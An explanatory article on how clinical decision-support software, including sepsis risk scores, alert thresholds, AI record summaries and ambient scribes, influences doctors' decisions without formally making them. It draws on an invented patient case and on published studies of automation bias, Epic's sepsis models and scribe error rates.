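# How AI shapes clinical decisions without making them, and how that influence is governed

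## What does it mean to influence a clinical decision without making it?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals have used simple forms, such as warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, for decades. Two newer kinds of software do similar work. A predictive model uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a clinical event, such as sepsis or cardiac arrest, and shows the result as a score, a ranking or an alert. A generative system writes new text, such as a note, a summary of the record, a draft reply to a patient or an answer to a clinical question. Most generative systems run on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt.

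When clinicians use these tools as support, the software has no formal authority to prescribe a drug or send a patient home. A clinician makes those decisions and signs for them. The software's output can still change what the clinician decides, and that change is indirect influence.

Older instruments also influenced decisions, but they left more of the interpretation to the doctor. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) explains that a laboratory analyser returns a potassium level for the doctor to interpret, whereas decision support returns an interpretation, such as a suggested diagnosis or a risk estimate, that enters the doctor's deliberation directly. Sánchez therefore treats the clinician and the system as a single unit to evaluate, since doctors can still be wrong when the model is accurate.

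### One patient, one day

Take an invented patient, Mrs Adler, who is 67 and had a knee replacement two days ago.

At 6.40 in the morning, a predictive model recalculates the risk of deterioration for everyone on the ward, and Mrs Adler's estimate rises from 4% to 11%. The model notifies a clinician only when a score is above the alert threshold of 15%, so no alert goes out. But the doctor on duty works down a list that the software sorts by score. Mrs Adler has moved from nineteenth place to third, and sixteen other patients have each dropped one place. The doctor sees her at half past seven instead of around ten.

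A patient is short of breath and slightly feverish. Her record runs to several hundred pages, so the doctor opens an AI-generated summary. It covers her operation, her diabetes and her blood pressure tablets, but omits an eleven-year-old letter from another hospital describing how her face swelled after a dose of penicillin. Nobody copied that reaction into her allergy list, so the usual allergy warning will not appear either.

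At the bedside the doctor uses an ambient scribe, a generative system that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. He has been undecided between pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that is a known danger after knee surgery and needs different treatment. The draft note lists the assessment as "likely hospital-acquired pneumonia". He corrects a date, signs the note and prescribes a penicillin-family antibiotic, but does not order the scan that would show a clot.

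The doctor made every one of these decisions, and his signature stands under each.

### A test for influence

An output influenced a decision if changing or removing the output, with everything else about the case unchanged, would have changed the decision. Let D(o) be the decision a clinician reaches in a given case after seeing output o, and D(∅) the decision the same clinician would reach in that case with no output. Then o influenced the decision if D(o) ≠ D(∅), or if D(o) ≠ D(o′) for some other output o′ that the software could realistically have produced. "Decision" has to include timing and things left undone, or the definition would miss both the early visit and the missing scan.

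The effect of an omission from a summary depends on whether the comparison is with no summary or a complete one. Without a summary, a doctor with thirty patients would probably have skimmed the last few notes, missed the old letter and prescribed the same antibiotic. With a complete summary, he would have chosen another drug. A hospital deciding whether the tool is worth having will mostly care about the first comparison, while someone investigating an allergic reaction will care about the second. Much of the disagreement over whether a tool "caused" a mistake probably comes from people making different comparisons.

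The test also detects influence when the clinician and software agree. Suppose a nurse had already asked the doctor to come at half past seven. The high score then made no difference compared with no score, but a low score might have led him to delay the visit. Counting how often clinicians override a tool misses such cases.

Nobody can observe both D(o) and D(∅) for the same patient at the same time, so researchers estimate influence by comparing groups of cases or clinicians. Asking clinicians whether the AI influenced them is a poor substitute. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025), a review, describes a randomised crossover study from 2023 in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to misleading output but denied in interviews that the AI had misled them.

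None of this makes influence bad. The ranking gained Mrs Adler two and a half hours, which could matter a great deal if she has a clot and the doctor orders the scan.

### Authority is a separate matter

Engineers have long ranked automation by how much control people hand over. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* applies Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale to medical software. At level 1 the user has full control, and at level 10 the machine acts without informing anyone. At levels 2 to 4 the system lays out options or recommends one, and the user makes most of the decisions. At level 5 the system carries out its preferred action if the user approves. Most of what happened to Mrs Adler would fall in the low levels, which do not distinguish a recommendation doctors nearly always follow from one they nearly always ignore.

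A newer proposal handles this better. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, sets out five levels of clinical autonomy. The last column below extends the invented example to show what each level might cover.

| Level | Name | What the software may do | An illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supply information | The summary of Mrs Adler's record |
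| A1 | Advisory decision support | Offer advice | The suggested diagnosis in the draft note |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action, which a person must authorise for this case before release | An antibiotic order, filled in and waiting for the doctor's approval |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within limits, with no authorisation of the individual case at the time | A repeat blood test that the software orders when her score passes 15% |
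| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care and adapt as it proceeds | Software that adjusts her treatment overnight |

The level depends on who authorises execution. Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the software prepares actions that are ready to run, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case before any of them goes ahead. The delegation boundary separates A2 from A3, where the software may act without such authorisation. The level applies to a combination of task and action within a particular workflow, so the same product can be at A1 on one ward and at A2 on another where the hospital has connected it to the ordering system.

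Liu and Liu use decision influence to describe a configuration, along with how far the tool's effects reach in time and how much its scope can adapt, but not to set the level. This implies, though they do not put it this way in their abstract, that a tool with very little authority may have a great deal of influence. The summary of Mrs Adler's record, for example, recommended nothing, but it may have mattered more to her than anything else that day.

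Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four stages, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, lists as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A clinician's approval comes just before the last stage, after software has already gathered and condensed the record. If the summary leaves out something relevant, a doctor can carefully check the proposed prescription against it and still miss an error.

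Scales that rank AI only by its authority can hide the risk from its influence on clinicians. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places automated charting and AI-assisted detection on radiographs at level 1, where the clinician is exclusively responsible and the AI cannot commit actions, and rates the relative risk there as "very low". That rating may be right for software whose errors a dentist would notice, but as a general rule it assumes that the clinician will catch the errors, which is uncertain. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, instead proposes reporting what the AI can recommend or prioritise separately from who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable, because a single autonomy label can hide such differences.

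The American Medical Association, a national body for US doctors, also separates some of these matters in a non-binding framework of 13 October 2026 for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, summarises its four topics: the AI's function, the evidence and risk, the AI's authority and the oversight of it, and accountability. The framework gives authority its own heading, but Kallur's summary does not list how far clinicians' decisions follow the AI's output as a topic.

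The five-level scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say that independent evaluation must still establish whether different people would classify the same tool alike. Mrs Adler's risk score shows why they might not. The score itself looks like A0, but the re-sorting of the list took effect without anyone's approval, and two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether changing the order in which a doctor sees patients counts as an "action".

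Janhonen and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether supporting a decision can be separated from making it. They use the term "decision substitution" for cases where a clinician formally adopts a recommendation that no person could properly assess in a reasonable clinical time. Vendors may describe a product that makes such recommendations as decision support, but clinicians under pressure to be productive may let it decide. In one example from the paper, a discharge-planning algorithm may find a patient fit to go home with physiotherapy although she cannot manage stairs and lives in a building without a lift, because its data include nothing about the stairs.

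Their warning about pressure is persuasive, but their criterion seems too broad because it depends on whether the clinician can assess every factor behind the output. A doctor who cannot tell how a model calculated 11% can still examine the patient and disagree, just as the clinician in the discharge example can ask about the stairs. If clinicians follow a tool whether it is right or wrong, that would show it has in practice taken over the decision, and researchers can measure this.

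### Relying too much, too little, or about right

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Janhonen and colleagues describe it as deferring to the system instead of investigating and judging for oneself. They distinguish it from automation complacency, in which a person wrongly assumes that the system is running smoothly and stops looking for trouble.

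Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on incorrect automated advice. The doctor makes one if Mrs Adler has a clot and he treats her for pneumonia because the draft note named it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The penicillin prescription is an omission error if the doctor assumed she had no history of reactions because the summary mentioned none. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, since the summary contains no wrong sentence to point to.

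Anchoring overlaps with automation bias but is distinct from it. It means adjusting too little from the first answer one has seen, which can equally come from a colleague or a referral letter. The doctor would have been anchoring if he had read "pneumonia" in the draft, then seen a clear chest X-ray and lowered his confidence only slightly. A doctor who writes down his own two candidate diagnoses before opening the draft starts from those instead.

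Clinicians can also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. A doctor who had seen too many false alarms might have glanced at Mrs Adler's new place on the list and still left her until ten. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

A doctor cannot follow that definition as an instruction, because at the bedside they do not yet know which outputs are right. An observer can only score appropriate reliance later. What Sánchez calls calibrated reliance is closer to something a clinician can practise. A doctor working this way decides what might be wrong with the patient before looking at the software's suggestion, weighs that suggestion alongside the other evidence, and investigates if the two conflict. At the other extreme, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician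 settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed two types of doctor.

The study of automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people used automated aids in simulated cockpits, and distinguished errors of omission from errors of commission. In one simulation, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false automated fire warning, even though the other cockpit indicators showed no sign of a fire. Janhonen and colleagues note that some researchers of that period proposed limiting automation to monitoring wherever it should not replace a person's own effort.

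In medicine, the problem appeared early with the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that many machines print with an automated diagnosis. Janhonen and colleagues cite a study in which automated diagnoses helped readers when they were correct and significantly reduced readers' accuracy when they were wrong. In their account, people defer because they save mental effort where they can, and a shortcut that gives the right answer most of the time is usually worth taking. Time pressure and workload strengthen the habit. Experienced users are no better protected, because complacency is partly learned from using a tool that is repeatedly right. The strength of the effect in medicine is less certain, since the evidence of harm in Sánchez's review came from smaller or non-randomised studies.

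The analogy with flying is limited because doctors get much less of the feedback that might teach them when to distrust the tool. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine is likely to learn of the mistake soon, while a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never find out what happened.

### How many clinicians use such tools

Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a survey of 1,007 clinicians that the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America released in November 2026. 89% said they had used AI for work in the past year, and 20% said they had received any formal training on it, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

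Thompson gives the figures by task for primary care doctors:

| Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Gathering information about medications | 78% |
| Gathering information about symptoms and conditions | 76% |
| Reviewing patients' test results or imaging | 53% |
| Writing clinical notes | 50% |
| Preparing patient instructions or after-visit summaries | 49% |
| Summarising or retrieving information from medical records | 47% |
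| Recording and transcribing appointments | 45% |

Nearly everything in this table would probably count as A0 or A1. The most common use is looking things up. The software has the least authority in this use, and doctors also consult it earliest, before they have settled on a diagnosis or a drug.

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) also found widespread AI use. Of the 1,692 physicians who took part in January and February 2026, over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, and the average number of uses had grown from 1.1 to 2.3. Its figures for single tasks are hard to compare with those from West Health-Gallup because the surveys covered different groups and described the tasks differently. For example, nearly 40% of physicians in the AMA survey used AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 78% of primary care doctors in the West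 Health-Gallup survey used it to look up medications. The overall shares are therefore safer to quote than the figures for any single task.

The West Health-Gallup center also surveyed 5,330 US adults. Thompson reports that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them, while 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, likewise describes patients' comfort as conditional on the clinician's power to override, which Mrs Adler's doctor had all day.

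Both clinician surveys rely on self-reports, and they measure use rather than influence. The 89% could include both a doctor who looked up one dose in March and a doctor who reads a generated summary before every visit. The surveys may also miss some exposure to AI, because none of the tasks in Thompson's report is a risk score or an alert, and a doctor who works down a list sorted by a predictive model may not think of that as using AI.

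## How do risk scores and alerts change what clinicians do?

Mrs Adler's doctor saw her early because the software had moved her up a list before he had formed a view of her case. Risk scores and alerts mostly work this way, directing a clinician's attention before the clinician makes a judgement. Much of the research concerns sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

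### From the record to the alert

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Every 15 minutes, the model combines these data into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. If the score passes the alert threshold, a clinician receives a message to consider treating the patient for sepsis. The clinician may then examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the message.

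Some patients have no reliable risk score to compare with an alert threshold. In the first hour of care, the sepsis model cannot score a patient reliably without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that, for this reason, up to 30% of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan had no reliable prediction before its onset.

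How a score is displayed also matters. An interruptive alert divides patients into those above and below a threshold, and its recipient learns nothing about those just below it. A ranked list, like the one on Mrs Adler's ward, shows every patient and changes only their order.

Someone has to choose the score at which a tool alerts clinicians. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's academic medical centre, set the threshold at six for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, within Epic's suggested range of five to eight. That choice determined which patients the tool brought to clinicians' attention.

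In principle, a hospital can set its alert threshold by weighing the benefit of useful alerts against the harm of needless ones. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, B the benefit of an alert when the patient has it, and H the harm of an alert when the patient doesn't. An alert is worth sending when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). A hospital that considers the benefit nine times as large as the harm should therefore send alerts above a probability of 10%. A hospital with fewer nurses might give more weight to the harm of each needless check and choose 20%. If the score is not a probability, each hospital first has to find out how often its own patients with a given score, such as 14 or 37, have sepsis.

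### What a lower threshold buys

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern patients who have sepsis or will develop it.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
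| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| True alerts | 30 | 40 |
| False alerts | 95 | 190 |
| All alerts | 125 | 230 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 17% |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 20 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold finds ten more patients but produces 105 more alerts, so fewer than one in ten of the additional alerts is correct. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who has to respond to the alerts and what they would otherwise be doing.

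When a condition is rarer, a larger share of alerts are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the higher threshold would produce 12 true alerts and 98 false ones. The positive predictive value would fall from 24% to 11%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Results from real hospitals are similar. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, close to the table's first column. Because only 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, the positive predictive value was just 14.5%. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at another Massachusetts health system. At one threshold, it found 82.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other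 patients, close to the second column, with a positive predictive value of 11.4%. Clinicians did not see the scores in either study.

The same threshold also performs differently across age groups. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, it flagged about a third of patients over 69 without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but missed about two-thirds of those with it. Nurses on a geriatric ward and on a ward of young adults would therefore have good reason to form opposite opinions of the tool.

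### Too many alerts, and none at all

Alert fatigue is clinicians' tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they receive more of them, especially false ones. The table understates the problem because it counts each patient once, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues counted by patient, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed hour by hour whether the model correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the ratio was 24 to one. Wong and colleagues, who studied 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, estimated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

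A nurse who dismisses 25 such alerts unread will be right in 24 cases. Staff learn this under-reliance from experience, and telling them to be more vigilant will probably not fix it. However, neither study measured how often clinicians ignored alerts, so the figures show that the conditions for alert fatigue exist, but not how much fatigue occurs.

Hospitals often respond by muting, which means suppressing further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting also worsened the model's performance, lowering its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) from 0.62 to 0.53 in the hour-by-hour analysis. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who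 develops the condition above one who does not, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They think this is probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, which then suppresses the alert that would have come near the onset.

The absence of an alert can mislead too. At the higher threshold in the example, 875 patients trigger no alert and 20 of them have sepsis, so their average risk is 2.3%, compared with 5% among all patients. But if a doctor has examined a patient and thinks the chance of sepsis is 40%, the lack of an alert should lower that estimate only to about 23%, which is still far too high to send the patient home. A doctor who treats the lack of an alert as ruling out sepsis makes an omission error.

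Even the 23% rests on the assumption that the model's score contains information the doctor does not have. If the score depends on what clinicians have already done, the lack of an alert may only mean that nobody has suspected sepsis yet.

### Does the score repeat what clinicians already suspect?

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had the condition. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could most plausibly have helped these patients.

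Singh traced the gap to how Epic built the model. Its developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and could learn little from cases they missed. Epic objected to the study's threshold. In a statement to Healthcare IT News for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it argued that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. This change would have reduced false alerts but missed even more patients.

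Kamran and colleagues then examined the timing directly, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same centre. They calculated the first version's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions. To judge when clinicians had recognised sepsis, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis.

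| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert that came before clinicians had acted was right about as often as a random pick from the hospital's patients. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect whether clinicians already think a patient has sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). For example, when a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order enters the record and raises the score, triggering an alert about something the doctor already suspects.

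Performance may have fallen partly because earlier predictions also have less data behind them. Kamran and colleagues recognised this and ran further analyses to separate the two effects. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Both claims could be true, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion adds no information but could still lead a busy nurse to start the antibiotic sooner.

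The second version performed better when Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same patients at four health systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the second version's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising the case, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues' results were more mixed. Under the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, its AUROC stayed the same when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order.

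The criticism that the score only reflects what the doctor already thinks is much weaker for the second version, though it still partly applies. It applies fully to the many hospitals still using the first version. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 organisations remained on the first.

The value of a few hours' warning depends on when researchers say sepsis began. Most of these studies use Sepsis-3, a definition that requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for cultures and antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read vignettes drawn from eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.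 Tuttle and colleagues found a median warning of two hours before sepsis. If the vignettes are typical, many alerts that count as early would come about five hours after these clinicians would have wanted to start treatment. The survey used only eight cases, and treating early is easier in a vignette than on a ward, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an alert before onset comes in time.

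Hospitals also cannot safely copy each other's thresholds. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres, where patients were more complex and sepsis often began later in the stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

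### What prompt and late responses can show

All of these studies measure how well a model predicts. For a sepsis tool, it matters more whether patients do better because clinicians receive its alerts. The best-known evidence that they do comes from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. Wong and colleagues note that its published AUROC is generally higher than the one they found for Epic's second version. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS in hospitals that were already using it, and reported lower mortality among patients whose clinicians responded promptly to an alert than among those whose clinicians responded late.

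Comparing death rates after prompt and late responses to an alert is closer to what a hospital wants to know than any AUROC, but the comparison can mislead because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond promptly or late. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. Whether or not the response is prompt, the half with obvious sepsis have a 10% risk of death, and the half whose sepsis is partly hidden by another illness have a 20% risk. If clinicians respond promptly to 400 of the obvious cases and 200 of the hidden ones, 80 of those 600 patients die (13.3%), compared with 70 of the 400 who get a late response (17.5%). Promptness appears to prevent about four deaths per 100 patients, but the difference arises only because clinicians responded promptly to more of the lower-risk patients.

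Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, such as age and blood pressure, but not fully for how hard each patient's illness was to recognise or how busy the ward was at the time. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians hurry to the patients who look closest to death.

A second limit is that both groups had an alert, so comparing them estimates the value of answering it quickly. Estimating the effect of the alert itself would require comparing care with it, D(o), to care without it, D(∅). A prompt doctor might have treated the patient just as fast without TREWS. The study therefore supports the view that a sepsis alert can be part of good care, but is weaker evidence that the alert causes good care.

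### A score that predicts the wrong thing

A model can also predict well and still direct attention badly. *The doctor's blind spot*, from the newsletter mlib, recounts how Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm in 2019. US hospitals and insurers used it to find patients with complex health needs who should receive additional care. Its developers measured need by past spending on health care. Black patients have historically incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because of barriers to access and gaps in insurance, so the algorithm gave them lower scores even though it did not use race as an input. Obermeyer's team estimated that measuring need by spending cut the number of Black patients flagged for extra help by more than half. When they rebuilt the algorithm to predict health outcomes, most of the disparity went away.

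Two hypothetical women have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One had $12,000 of care last year, while the other had $7,000 because she lives two bus rides from the clinic and missed appointments. A model may correctly predict that neither woman's costs will change next year. If the programme takes patients with predicted costs above $10,000, the second woman's doctor won't be prompted to consider her. He could still refer her, but a count of overrides would again miss the tool's influence.

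Changing the threshold would not fix this fault. Lowering it to $6,000 would include the second woman, but it would also admit many healthier people whose care was expensive. Among equally sick patients, it would still favour those who could already get care easily.

### When a prediction changes its own result

Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 30% risk of an event. Clinicians treat all of them, which halves the risk, so 15 events occur instead of the 30 the model predicted. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk, although its estimate was correct for every patient before treatment, and treatment prevented 15 events.

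The model will also seem to have become worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Suppose the hospital also has 900 unflagged patients with a 3% risk, or 27 expected events. The AUROC of flagged against unflagged patients would be 0.73 if nobody acted on the flags, but it falls to 0.63 with treatment. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might therefore switch off a tool that was helping to prevent events.

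A poor prognosis can instead lead to less treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer from radiotherapy that will not help them. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate and reserves treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

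Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, 20 of the fast group survive, and still 60 of the slow group. Under the new policy, 20 more people die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two properties separately. A model is harmful to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. It is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. In their simplest case, clinicians previously treated everyone or no one, and now use the model to treat one of two groups. Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in AUROC reveals whether that group did better or worse:

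| Clinicians used to treat | They now treat only | A rise in AUROC means | A fall in AUROC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy is in the first row, and the 100 flagged patients are in the last.

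They prove a similar result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the event. Under their assumptions, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed treatment for any group in which treatment makes a difference, so it has been useless for choosing treatment.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a narrow setting. In practice, models use many features, doctors were already treating some patients and not others before the model was introduced, and they do not always follow a threshold. Populations also change, so a falling AUROC may only mean that the model does not suit this year's patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose the table for reviewing a tool that a hospital has deployed without proper evaluation. For a new tool, they prefer a trial that gives some randomly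 chosen caregivers access to the model and withholds it from others, because accuracy after deployment cannot by itself measure the tool's influence.

They also suggest that a beneficial, self-defeating effect could change how we interpret results such as the 2021 Michigan finding about Epic's first version. That is possible, but it seems unlikely to vindicate the model, because it rarely identified patients before clinicians had begun to act. The definition of sepsis also complicates the argument. When a clinician responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, those orders meet part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a false alert can help create the case that appears to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures for the second version, which was live during their study. But they note that sepsis rates did not change significantly after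 the switch, and that all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version.

This kind of feedback does the most damage when a prediction can lead doctors to end treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients might fall below that threshold. Once doctors stop offering them ECMO, their survival may worsen, and the hospital will collect no evidence that improvements in ECMO have made the old estimate too low.

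Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe the same problem for patients in a coma. Doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of that prediction, and the patient dies. When the patient would have died anyway, *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prediction "operative", because acting on it changes only how the death comes about. It calls a prediction "transformative" when acting on it changes the outcome itself. The records show a poor prognosis followed by a death whether or not the patient would have woken, so a model that learns from them will count the prediction as correct in both cases.

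## How do AI-written notes, summaries and answers shape clinical choices?

While a risk score mainly affects which patient a clinician sees and when, generated text affects what the clinician knows about the patient and which explanations come to mind first. Cotterill, a trainee clinical scientist in Britain's National Health Service, argues in an article for BCS, a professional computing body, that the doctor may then never consider the alternatives. Cotterill adds that a senior colleague checking the plan afterwards would have to think of them unprompted.

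The claim that AI-written text shapes clinical choices rests mostly on argument, and the evidence for it differs between the text's four main uses: ambient scribes, chart summaries, draft replies to patients, and tools that answer clinical questions.

### Ambient scribes

An AI scribe condenses a conversation into a page or so. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, points out that this takes judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. The software now makes that selection first, and the doctor may read its draft before settling on a plan. The next clinician, who was not in the room, may have nothing else to go on. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of scribes, notes that audio-only tools miss body language and visible distress. If a patient winces and says "not too bad", the note will probably record only the words.

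At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and checked 356 of its draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included. Hallucinations, or content the software made up, appeared in 11.5%, and 9.3% misused something people had really said. For example, one draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

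Most of the errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which a doctor reading it may well notice. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which together can be an early sign of cancer. A colleague who reads that note a month later will see nothing in it that prompts them to consider cancer.

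In the vendor's data on 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. They found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of the untouched notes probably needed no changes, and leaving a note untouched isn't necessarily a sign of inattention. Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either, because individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and some of that range is probably a matter of style.

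The physicians had to notice omissions from memory, after reading the draft. If the draft had led them to forget something, they would not have counted it. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing notes with transcripts. The study ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the resulting 565 notes for errors. An error counted only if it survived review by models instructed to refute it wherever they defensibly could. By that strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. An independent clinician checked 12 of the findings without knowing their status and upheld all of them. Fox is based at the company Composo, but the audit did not cover any of its authors' own products.

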